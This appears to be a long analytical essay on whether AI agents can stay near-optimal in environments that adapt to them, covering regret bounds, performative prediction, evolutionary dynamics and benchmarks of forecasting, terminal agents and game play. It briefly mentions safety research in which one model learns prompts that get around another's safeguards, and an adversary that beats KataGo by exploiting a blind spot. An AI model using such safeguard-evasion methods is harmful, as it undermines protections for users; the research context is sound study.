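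An agent that keeps adapting without improving its success rate also doesn't necessarily have regret. Suppose foxes and rabbits both become faster, and foxes still catch 20% of the rabbits they chase. A fox as slow as its ancestors would now catch only 5%. The foxes' success rate hasn't improved, but they may be near-optimal if no faster fox is possible.

### Does progress undermine itself?

Trivedi and colleagues apply the objection to AI. They imagine three restaurant-booking systems in 2027 that learn to make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end the evening with empty tables, even though each system has pursued its objective perfectly.

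In symbols, their definition of endogenous non-stationarity is that others' responses to a policy $\pi$ change the transition probabilities $P$ or the rewards $R$:

$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,a) \neq P(s'\mid s,a) \quad\text{or}\quad R_\pi(s,a) \neq R(s,a).$$

Here $P$ and $R$ describe the environment before anyone responds to the policy, and $P_\pi$ and $R_\pi$ describe it after. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the resulting difference in performance, $J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$, where $J_{\text{train}}$ is the return on historical data and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is the return once others have adapted.

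Their boldest claim is that optimization can be *self-undermining*, meaning that the policy change that most improves performance on historical data makes performance worse in deployment. They prove that this happens when others respond smoothly to the policy, their responses hurt the deployer, and this harm outweighs the direct benefit of the change.

Suppose a trading firm notices that a share tends to rise on Fridays, and it invests a fraction $\theta$ of its money in this pattern. On past data it would earn $\theta$, so investing everything looks best. Once it starts trading, rivals copy it and the pattern weakens by a fraction $k\theta$, so it earns $\theta(1-k\theta)$. If $k = 1$, a firm that invests everything earns nothing, while one that invests half earns the maximum of 0.25, so investing everything has a regret of 0.25. Above one half, investing more reduces the firm's actual profit,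 even though it would have increased profit on past data.

If $k = 0.4$, the firm earns 0.6 by investing everything. This is 0.4 less than predicted from past data, but no smaller investment would earn more. The train-test-deploy gap is large even though the firm's regret is zero. A gap shows that the developer was too optimistic, but the agent may still be optimal. Even when $k = 1$, a best policy exists, and a firm could find it by trying different investments and observing its actual profits.

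Some of the evidence that Trivedi and colleagues collect fits their conditions. Whenever a search engine changes its ranking rules, website owners work out how to exploit the new ones, which makes the results worse. Other cases don't fit. Pricing algorithms that learn alongside each other adapt to one another, but this can keep prices above the competitive level, which raises the deployers' profits at customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues also treat it as a sign of self-undermining when people who rely on satellite navigation lose their sense of direction. This harms those people, but it doesn't make the recommended routes any worse. Tasks often change in response to the agent, but the change undermines the agent only under narrower conditions.

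Trivedi and colleagues doubt that an agent can avoid the problem by predicting how others will respond. They argue that a new system creates situations with no historical record, that people react to predictions about themselves, and that an agent modelling others who are modelling it can only do so to a limited depth. They point to financial markets, where decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling haven't produced reliable long-range forecasts. This is good evidence that foresight is limited, but the limits apply to every trader. If nobody can predict the market, a trader who earns the average return may have very little regret against the best policy available with the same information.

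*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about tasks with intelligent opponents. It lists five properties that make some purely digital tasks resist automation however good models become. One is *adversarial co-evolution*, in which opponents keep adapting to exploit the AI's behaviour in an arms race that never converges. Li cites work that gives three reasons for this. Most classifiers are built on the assumption that the data don't depend on the classifier, which is false for spam, fraud and hacking. Defenders must protect every weak point because an attacker needs only one. Retraining on past attacks also can't prevent new ones, because attackers look for whatever the current model relies on.

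These are good reasons to expect that no fixed classifier will stay best. But Li defines the race as one that never converges, so the definition can't show that real tasks behave this way. Li's own examples are mixed. The paper opens with spam filtering as a task that AI handles well, but later uses the detection of AI-generated spam on a hobby forum to illustrate adversarial co-evolution.

Some policies also work against an opponent who knows them. Suppose a fraudster gains €100 from each unchecked payment and loses €300 for each checked one. If the company checks a random quarter of all payments, the fraudster gains $0.75 \times 100 - 0.25 \times 300 = 0$ on average, and knowing the policy doesn't help. The policy works until someone invents an attack that the checks can't detect.

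### When no strategy stays best

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case in which the best strategy keeps changing as the population adapts. Suppose half of a population plays rock, 30% play paper and 20% play scissors, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Paper scores 0.3 on average, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Paper therefore spreads until scissors has the advantage, and scissors then spreads until rock does. In the *replicator equation*, the standard model in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average, this cycle never ends. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a similar cycle in 1996 among male side-blotched lizards in California, whose three mating strategies each beat one of the others and lose to the third.

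Under competition, better strategies always spread at the expense of worse ones, just as in the selection argument, but the most common strategy is often about to lose.

John Maynard Smith and George Price responded to cases like this in 1973 by replacing the optimum with an equilibrium. Let $E(S,T)$ be the payoff from playing strategy $S$ against $T$. A strategy $S$ is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every alternative $T$, either

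$$E(S,S) > E(T,S), \quad\text{or}\quad E(S,S) = E(T,S)\ \text{ and }\ E(S,T) > E(T,T).$$

Once nearly everyone plays $S$, a rare alternative either does worse than $S$ immediately, or does equally well at first and then worse as it meets copies of itself. Each individual then has no regret given what the others do, although they might all do better if they all behaved differently, as with the ducks that crowded one end of the pond. If a population has reached such a strategy, the objection fails for its individual members.

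Whether a population reaches one depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the candidate is to play each option a third of the time. If a win adds more than a loss subtracts, this mixture is evolutionarily stable and the cycles shrink towards it. If a loss subtracts more, the cycles grow. If the two are equal, as above, a rare player who always chooses rock does exactly as well as the mixture, so the mixture isn't evolutionarily stable and the cycles continue. The mixture is also safe but not always the best choice. It earns nothing on average against the population above, where paper would earn 0.3.

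Some online learning methods guarantee low regret even if an opponent chooses the rewards. For example, multiplicative weights gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have done well so far. With ten actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, a learner that sees what every action would have earned can keep its expected total regret below about 107, or roughly 1% of the maximum total reward. Trivedi and colleagues write that regret bounds in online learning assume limited change between training and deployment, but this bound does not require that assumption.

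Standard regret bounds compare the learner with the best fixed action, given the rewards that actually occurred, and ignore how others would have behaved if the learner had acted differently. Suppose two traders repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, and a trader who cooperates while the other cheats earns 0. The second trader copies whatever the first did in the previous round. If the first always cheats, it soon earns 1 a round. It has no regret by the standard measure, because cooperating in any of those rounds would have earned it 0. But if it had cooperated from the start, the second trader would have cooperated too, and the first would have earned 3 a round. Compared with that policy, its normalised regret is 67%. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proved in 2012 that no method can guarantee low regret against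 every opponent with unlimited memory when regret accounts for how the opponent would have responded.

### Evolving to a fitness minimum

Selection can also lead a population to a position worse than any nearby. *Adaptive dynamics*, a branch of evolutionary theory, studies how a population changes as slightly different variants appear and either spread or die out. In a standard example, a population of birds eats seeds, most of them medium-sized, and each bird competes mostly with birds that have similar beaks.

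Let $x$ be the beak size of the resident birds, with 0 as the size suited to the most common seeds. The food supply can support a number of birds proportional to $e^{-x^2/8}$. Competition between birds of sizes $x$ and $y$ is proportional to $e^{-(y-x)^2/2}$, so it weakens as their beaks become less alike. A rare variant of size $y$ then grows at the rate

$$s(y,x) = 1 - e^{-(y-x)^2/2}\cdot\frac{e^{-x^2/8}}{e^{-y^2/8}},$$

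as a share of the fastest possible growth. The fraction on the right compares the number of residents with the number of birds that the variant's own food could support.

If the residents have beaks of size 1, a variant at 0.8 grows at a rate of about 6%, while one at 1.2 shrinks at about 4%. Variants closer to 0 keep outcompeting the residents until the whole population is at 0. The residents' numbers then match their food supply, so their growth rate is zero. But a variant at 1 or −1 grows at 31%, because it avoids most of the competition. Every variant near 0 also does better than the residents, so the population is at a point of minimum fitness, even though selection favoured the better beak at each step.

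The population usually doesn't stay at the minimum. If birds with larger and smaller beaks don't interbreed, it splits into two groups. If they do interbreed, they keep producing offspring with intermediate beaks, and the population may remain at the minimum. The outcome also depends on how widely birds compete. If we replace $e^{-(y-x)^2/2}$ with $e^{-(y-x)^2/18}$, birds compete even with others whose beaks are quite different. Having a different beak size then gives little advantage, and size 0 becomes evolutionarily stable. Similarly, if companies all design their AI systems for the most common customer, a specialised rival could do better than any of them.

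*Self-propelled evolution on regenerating landscapes* (Heyde and Mahadevan, 2026) models this feedback. In its equations, a trait becomes less fit as more of the population has it and recovers when few do. Without feedback, mean fitness rises at the rate given by Fisher's theorem, so it never falls. Feedback subtracts a term from that rate, which is larger when the environment responds more strongly, and mean fitness fluctuates. Even a population that starts on a flat landscape uses up the resources around it, which creates slopes on either side, and splits into two groups that move apart. With three or more types, the population can also cycle or change chaotically.

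The model helps us assess another reply to the objection. AI developers can update an AI system in days, while laws and habits take months or years to change. A system that adapts much faster than the rest of the world might treat it as fixed and stay close to the best response at all times.

Consider their model with only two types. Let $p$ be the first type's share of the population and $q$ its fitness, with $1-p$ and $1-q$ for the second type. Their equations then reduce to

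$$\dot p = p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot q = -\varepsilon\, q(1-q)(2p-1),$$

where a small $\varepsilon$ means that the environment responds slowly. The equations stay the same if we run time backwards and swap the two fitnesses. For every period when the majority has the fitter type, there is therefore an equally long one when it has the less fit type. Over a full cycle, mean fitness is exactly 1/2, the same as if the population had always been evenly split. This is true however small $\varepsilon$ is. While one type dominates, the other becomes extremely rare, and it needs as long to recover as it spent declining.

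Speed alone therefore doesn't make a population near-optimal. A developer can do better by keeping old versions of its system and switching to them deliberately, which the model doesn't allow. A fast agent that treats everything else as fixed can also cause slow damage. A shop that resets its prices every hour may choose the most profitable price each time and still lose its customers over several years, because the effect of any single price change is too small to notice.

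### Retraining on data that the system has changed

Developers usually respond to change by retraining on recent data. *Performative prediction*, which Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt introduced in 2020, is the study of what happens when those data depend on the model. Let $D(f)$ be the distribution of outcomes $z$ when model $f$ is in use. Trivedi and colleagues give the definition of its *performative risk*:

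$$PR(f) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(f)}\big[\ell(f,z)\big],$$

where $\ell(f,z)$ is the loss from predicting with $f$ when the outcome is $z$. Ordinary training keeps the data fixed while it looks for a better $f$, but here every change to $f$ also changes the data.

Suppose a shop publishes a forecast $\theta$ of how far a book's sales will exceed their normal level. Readers buy books they expect to be popular, so average sales are $1 + e\theta$ above normal, where $e$ measures how strongly readers respond. Each month the shop sets its forecast to the average of the latest sales. For a forecast of crowding on a road, $e$ is negative, because drivers avoid roads they expect to be busy. The table starts from a forecast of 0. In the last column, the forecaster moves only halfway to the latest average each time.

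| Retraining | $e = 0.5$ | $e = 1.2$ | $e = -1.5$ | $e = -1.5$, half steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 | −1.63 | 0.40 |
| Eventually | 2 | diverges | diverges | 0.4 |

The self-consistent forecast is $1/(1-e)$, and each full retraining multiplies the distance from it by $e$. Retraining therefore converges if $e$ is between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough relative to the shape of the loss function.

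When $e = -1.5$, the forecaster overreacts, and smaller steps solve the problem. A learner facing opponents that push back may therefore do best by adapting more slowly, whereas it should adapt faster when outside drift speeds up. When $e = 1.2$, small steps don't help, because sales rise by more than the forecast does. A forecast of −5 would be right on average, since it would produce sales of $1 - 1.2 \times 5 = -5$. A good policy therefore exists, but each retraining takes the shop further from it. In practice, readers' enthusiasm has limits, so the forecast would probably settle at a high value instead of growing forever.

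Even if retraining converges, the stable point may not be the optimum. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged, and *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model. In the example with $e = 0.5$, a forecast of 2 is both as long as the spread of sales stays constant. Now suppose that popularity makes sales less predictable, so their standard deviation is half the forecast. The average squared error is then the squared gap between forecast and mean plus the variance:

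$$(1 - 0.5\theta)^2 + 0.25\theta^2 = 1 - \theta + 0.5\theta^2.$$

This is lowest at $\theta = 1$, where it equals 0.5, and is twice as high at the stable point, $\theta = 2$. If the shop starts at the optimum, it will observe average sales of 1.5, raise its forecast and end up at 2. A developer that sees its model stop changing could easily conclude that training has succeeded.

### When each action looks best

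An agent that learns by trial and error can settle on a bad policy in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. It gives the example of self-driving cars that are known to be careful. Other drivers cut them off because it seems safe, so the cars' journeys take longer.

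They formalize a thought experiment called Newcomb's problem, in which the reward depends on what someone has predicted the agent will do, and they see it as a simple version of the driving case. Suppose a company's cars drive assertively on a share $p$ of trips, and other drivers know $p$. With the paper's numbers, an assertive trip earns $10p$ on average and a careful one earns $5 + 10p$. Whatever $p$ is, being careful earns 5 more on any particular trip. But the average over all trips is

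$$p(10p) + (1-p)(5+10p) = 5 + 5p,$$

which is highest when the cars always drive assertively. An agent that compares actions will learn to drive carefully and earn 5, although the best policy earns 10. Its normalised regret is 50%, even if it has estimated the value of each action perfectly. These rewards leave out the harm that assertive driving might do to other people.

Bell and colleagues prove a general theorem for *value-based* learners, such as Q-learning, which estimate how good each action is and increasingly choose the one they estimate to be best. If such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. Always driving carefully is ratifiable, but always driving assertively isn't. If rewards and transitions change smoothly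 with the policy, an optimal policy and a ratifiable one both exist, but they needn't be the same.

The agent may also never settle on a policy. In the problem Death in Damascus, a man chooses between two cities, and Death waits for him in whichever city his policy makes more likely. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half of the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action that currently looks best can't converge to this policy. Bell and colleagues also simulated rock-paper-scissors with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss, against an opponent that plays each option with the same probability as the agent. The agents kept switching between options, in cycles that grew longer. Bell and colleagues think such agents can't converge in this game but haven't proved it. The result fits evolutionary theory, in which the cycles also grow when the penalty for losing is larger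 than the reward for winning.

Some of their results are positive. In a version of Death in Damascus where the two cities aren't equally good, an agent that reduced its random exploration slowly enough reliably found the optimal mixture. They also expect most real problems to resemble these examples only partly. For example, most of what happens around a self-driving car depends on its actions and not on its reputation. Their theorems cover only simple value-based methods.

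An agent could avoid the trap by learning the value of whole policies. The company would have its cars drive assertively long enough for other drivers to adjust, then compare the results. This makes the problem an ordinary search for the best policy, but each trial takes as long as others need to respond. If drivers need six months to learn how a fleet behaves, the company gets two trials a year, however many trips its cars make.

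### Training against opponents that adapt

Developers can also improve an agent before release through co-evolution, which means training it alongside opponents, tasks or evaluators that adapt to it. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. In some safety research, for example, one model learns to write prompts that get around another's safeguards while the other learns to refuse them. To train AlphaStar, a system that plays a strategy video game, researchers added opponents that specialised in exploiting its weaknesses. They also kept past versions as opponents, because an agent that forgets how to beat a strategy once rivals stop using it can end up cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors.

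*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the evaluator improves together with the agents it judges. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents edit their own code. With a fixed test, agents tend to stop improving once they have learned everything the test can measure. Here, an AI reviewer also scores the agents' work, and rival reviewers evolve alongside it.

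The task changes only at the end of each period, or *epoch*, during which the reviewer stays the same. A rival can then replace the reviewer only by scoring better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, sometimes combined with a test of whether it rejects work that earlier reviewers wrongly accepted. After a replacement, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer, since they measured something else. If replacement depends only on the examples with known answers, and each reviewer's estimated score is within one percentage point of its true score, the new reviewer's true score can be at most two percentage points below the old one's.

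Iacob and colleagues tested the method on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The method's best coding agent solved 82.1% of tasks that the search hadn't used, compared with 75.0% for the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. In scientific writing, which has no answer key, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the co-evolved writers, up from 21.8%. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, according to the University of Cambridge.

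These results show that a moving target can help training, but they don't refute the premise that convergence requires a stable one. The method keeps the target fixed within each epoch and ties each replacement to data that never change. Where such data are lacking, as in scientific writing, Iacob and colleagues can identify only the best agent of each epoch and have to use outside judges to compare these agents afterwards. A deployed system's opponents can change tactics at any time, and nobody checks them against known answers first. Training with adaptive opponents prepares an agent for deployment only if real opponents adapt in similar ways.

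### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

In all the examples above, we can write down the possible strategies before the game begins. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) argues that this is impossible in the real world. It builds on the idea of an *affordance*, an opportunity or obstacle that matters to an agent's goals, such as a possible use of an object. A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or weigh down a tarpaulin, and new goals and new objects will create uses that nobody has thought of.

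Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms can't deal with affordances, and that only organisms can discover and exploit new ones. They therefore think computers can't fully achieve general intelligence, though they accept that powerful AI systems with quite general abilities may be possible. They illustrate the kind of thinking they mean with a puzzle that is hard to solve as algebra but easy for someone who counts the closed loops in the digits.

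Plausibly, nobody can list every use of a brick, but people still improvise uses when they need them, and a program might too. Solving the puzzle requires looking at digits as shapes instead of quantities, but a program can also try several ways of looking at a problem.

A best policy can also exist without such a list. A robot with ten motors that each have 100 settings has $10^{20}$ possible positions, and anything it could do with a brick is some sequence of them. For a stated goal and a limited time, there are finitely many such sequences, so some way of choosing among them does best. We may be unable to find this policy or describe it in terms of uses, but the robot can still come close to it.

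The robot's regret depends on the information available to the comparison policy. If neither people nor machines can foresee a new use, failing to foresee it adds no regret against the best policy with the same information. The robot would have regret if organisms could discover uses that no algorithm can, as Roli and colleagues claim. But their claim doesn't establish how much performance the robot would lose, and a machine that missed one valuable use in a hundred might still be near-optimal.

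The argument is a stronger objection to proofs of near-optimality. As the fair coin example showed, a meta-trained predictor has no guarantee in an environment outside its training mixture. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that covers every environment a computer program could generate, so no one has to list the environments in advance, but no computer can calculate its predictions exactly. Tests have the same limitation as training mixtures, because developers can use only tasks that someone has already thought of. An agent could therefore be near-optimal at tasks that don't exist yet, but no one could establish this before the tasks appear.

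## Tests of AI systems in changing environments

Developers can test an AI system on events that happened after its training or on changes an experimenter introduces, but not on tasks nobody has thought of. Most such tests compare the system with its own earlier score, with people or with rival systems. Only a few compare it with the best performance any agent could have achieved.

### Events after training

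A frozen language model has no information about events after its training data end unless someone supplies it. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy. They used language models to write 31,510 questions from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024, such as which baseball player would go on the injured list before a given game. Over those five years, the tested models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions.

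Part of this decline isn't regret. A model whose training data end in 2023 may remember the answer to a question about 2021, but it has to predict the answer to one about 2024, as would any agent with the same information. Letting the models look up recent news articles helped, but their accuracy still declined. Missing facts may therefore not be the only problem, though the later questions may have been harder or the archive of articles too small.

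*TiEBe* (2025) tested how well models recall notable events around the world. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but dropped for 2023 to 2025, the period in which the models' training data ended. Most models also refused to answer more often. This is sensible, since refusing to answer a question about an unfamiliar event leads to less regret than inventing an answer.

*Test of Time* (2025) found no decline when it tested eight frontier models on questions that a language model had written from research papers spanning 26 months. It also had a language model rephrase questions on which earlier researchers had found a decline, without changing the solutions, and the decline disappeared. Some of the apparent decline in other tests may therefore come from models doing unusually well on wording they had seen in training.

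These results are compatible because a model can often solve a problem from a new paper using knowledge that hasn't changed, but it can't work out who was injured last week by reasoning alone. All three tests measure changes in a model's own score, so they don't show how close its answers are to the best possible ones.

### Updates by the developer

A developer can also keep a product current by continuing to train the model. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated such updates by training models with up to three billion parameters on 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, one month at a time. For comparison, they trained a model from scratch roughly every two years on data from all the months so far.

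Models trained only on each new month's pages predicted those pages well but forgot much of what they had learned from older ones. Mixing old pages into the training data reduced the forgetting. But if every month so far gets an equal share, the newest month makes up less than 1% of the data by the end, and the model learns little from it. Q-learning with shrinking steps also learns too little from new data.

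The best general method gave each new month's pages a fixed share of the training data, such as half, and made the learning steps smaller over the years. It nearly matched the models trained from scratch while using 2.6 times less computation. The best mixture of old and new pages depended on the subject. Old pages helped with mathematics and NumPy, a stable programming library, but could hurt with PyTorch, which changes quickly.

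Newly collected web data also contain a lot of old material. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updates models on educational web pages collected after their original training data ended. Only 30% to 40% of the page addresses had never appeared in an earlier collection.

Li and colleagues' test measures regret against a named comparison policy, which is rare in this field. But that policy is not optimal, because each comparison model is used for about two years and becomes outdated. The result shows that regular updates can be nearly as good as occasional retraining, at least for small models.

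### Rewards and rules that shift

Other experiments test whether a frozen model can track changes using its context. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a game with four options and 300 rounds. The options' average payoffs start at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points, then drift randomly while moving back towards 50, so the option that starts out best soon loses most of its advantage. Players see only the payoff of the option they choose. The language models received a record of their past choices and payoffs before every round.

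The 31 human players had the lowest dynamic regret. Models that answered immediately did much worse, while those that reasoned first came closer to the humans. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 also beat standard algorithms, which were designed for fixed rewards. Models tended to commit to an option early, as if rewards were fixed, and to adjust only after much contrary evidence.

The differences look smaller as a share of total reward. With the experiment's settings, a player who chooses at random earns about 50 points a round in the long run and the dynamic oracle earns about 60, so even random choice has a normalised regret of about 16%. The oracle's choices also take into account the random noise in each payoff, which no real player can know in advance. The experiment therefore shows that people did better than these models, which have since been superseded, but it doesn't show how close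 people or models came to the best policy possible with the same information.

Newer models also struggle when rules change without warning. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 256 simulated episodes set in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each episode, the agent sees a series of cases, each described by several numbers, and picks one of four responses to each case, from the weakest intervention to the strongest. A hidden rule determines which response is best. The agent can make up its own cases and see what each response would earn. At some point, the rule changes so that one number stops mattering, another matters in its place, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

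A score of 0 corresponds to random choice and 100 to always choosing the best response. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67, GPT-6 Sol 62 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, 8. Six models did clearly better than chance before the change, and their scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately after it. By the last two batches of cases, they had partly recovered but were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level.

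The agents often failed to identify what had changed. In 36% of the relevant episodes, they gave the same description of the rule before and after the change. They detected new factors more reliably than reversals in the effects of familiar ones. Requiring them to test more made-up cases didn't help, but leaving past cases in their context raised the average score by about 9 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative cases to test, but didn't measure this directly.

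Removing the rule change raised the average score by only 6 points. The eight models averaged 37 with the change, so about nine-tenths of the gap between their average and 100 had other causes, such as never fully learning the original rule. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the policy that scores 100 knows the rules from the start. The standard version of the test also deletes past cases from the agent's context, though a real product might keep them. The best model's regret against the best policy with the same information is therefore at most 33 points on this scale, and probably less.

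*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar errors in a simulated world where hazards spread and the rules can change partway through. Some agents committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules and didn't revise it after the rules changed. Others checked their assumptions more often, which made them more efficient but could leave tasks unfinished.

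### When a familiar method stops working

An agent can know how to do a task and still fail because something it relied on has changed. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using agents that type commands into a computer. They took tasks that a model had already solved, identified an assumption behind the solution and made it false. For example, if the solution saved a file in a certain folder, they might make that folder read-only. The instructions and the definition of success stayed the same, and nobody told the agents about the change.

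The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt in two of the three collections they used.

| Model | Endless Terminals, unchanged | Endless Terminals, changed | Terminal-Bench 2, unchanged | Terminal-Bench 2, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
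| Average of seven models | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the unchanged tasks but much worse on the changed ones. A company choosing between them by their scores on unchanged tasks would pick the model that adapts less well. This is a practical problem for the selection argument, because developers and customers usually compare models on fixed tests.

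Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss, but they had often already seen evidence of the change and failed to interpret it. Weaker agents tended to repeat a method that had just failed and then give up. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on tasks with such changes, and it improved both on new tasks with changes and on tasks without them. This supports the view that varied training can teach a system to adapt.

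Singh and colleagues kept only changes that broke the original solution, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how often ordinary software updates cause failures. They also made sure every changed task was solvable, and GPT-5.5 solved each one at least once while they were building the test, without being told about the change. Compared with a policy that always succeeds, GPT-5.5's normalised regret was about 25% on the changed tasks from Endless Terminals and 20% on those from Terminal-Bench 2.

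### Unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs AI tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In this test, an agent enters a simple video game without instructions and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games. According to the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI model at release scored 0.50%. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on comparable terms.

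The same model scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with context-management features designed by OpenAI. This suggests that much of its remaining difficulty was keeping track of what it had already seen and done. For a frozen system, the software that manages its context can matter as much as a new model.

The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months came from new models, so it reflects further training by developers. Each score measures how well one model learns a game from its context. The scores take into account how many actions the model needs compared with people, who also waste moves in a game they have never played. Even a perfect score would mean only that a model learns as efficiently as people, which may be less than optimal.

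The environments in ARC-AGI-3 are new but stable, so an agent that has worked out what a button does can keep relying on it. The test gives strong evidence that AI systems have become much better at learning such environments. In an environment that keeps changing, an agent must also notice when its knowledge is out of date. The models in AdaExploreBench often failed to do this, even after learning the first rule.

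### Live forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test AI systems on real events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Metaculus (2026), which runs such tournaments, said in February 2026 that people still forecast better than AI models. It projected that AI systems could overtake its user community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a ship. Entrants earned the most points by staying closest to the true answer for longest, so responding quickly to news helped. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in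 less than 150 hours and beat four start-ups that had together raised over $15 million.

These forecasters are built on general language models and learn about new events by reading. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an agent that interpreted Amharic election results from Ethiopia and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. Dai and colleagues had found that looking up articles didn't stop older models' accuracy from declining, but those models could search only a limited archive. The tournament results suggest that stronger models with better research tools can largely make up for outdated training data.

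The people who enter Metaculus's tournaments aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute made a more demanding comparison on its own benchmark and reported in July 2026 that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best track records. Parity means that the difference was not statistically significant. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI systems are as good as people.

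None of these comparisons measures near-optimality, because nobody knows how predictable the events were. According to Hindustan Times, weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Politics and markets may have similar limits, and the best forecasters could already be close to them or still well short of them. The Metaculus Cup also covers only about four months, and AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test over several years.

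To choose an action, an agent has to predict what would happen if it took that action, as well as forecast what will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts interviewed for the article thought that AI systems still trailed top superforecasters on such questions.

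### Trading and running a business

Some developers now let their AI forecasters trade. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting start-up, began with $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi and that its portfolio had grown by 6% since June. A developer at Preseen, another start-up, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a founder's claim that his company is beating the stock market by 25%, but notes that this could be luck.

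Luck could in principle explain even the largest of these gains. At fair odds, a gambler who starts with $35 has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of reaching $1.94 million, so if a million people tried, about 18 could succeed. We hear about the developer because his return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, just as we would hear about the last of Borel's coin-tossers. Skill is also a plausible explanation, since Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. But a strategy that works with small bets may stop working with large ones, because large bets move the price against the trader.

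A system that made a profit did better than some of the traders it bet against. To measure its regret, we would also need to know how much the best trader with the same information could have earned.

Simulated businesses allow a rough comparison of this kind. In Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year and must deal with unreliable suppliers and changing demand. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, the best result up to then. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would earn about $63,000, which implies a normalised regret of nearly 90%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this figure shouldn't be taken as a measure of current systems.

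### Opponents that search for weaknesses

An agent that beats every ordinary opponent can still lose to one trained to beat it. In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, and the adversary ended up winning more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

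The adversary played Go so badly that amateurs could beat it, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a loop of stones and then surrounding the loop. KataGo didn't recognise that the loop was in danger until it was too late. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. Because the adversary was so easy to beat, KataGo's normalised regret against it was over 95%, although it was close to zero against most human players.

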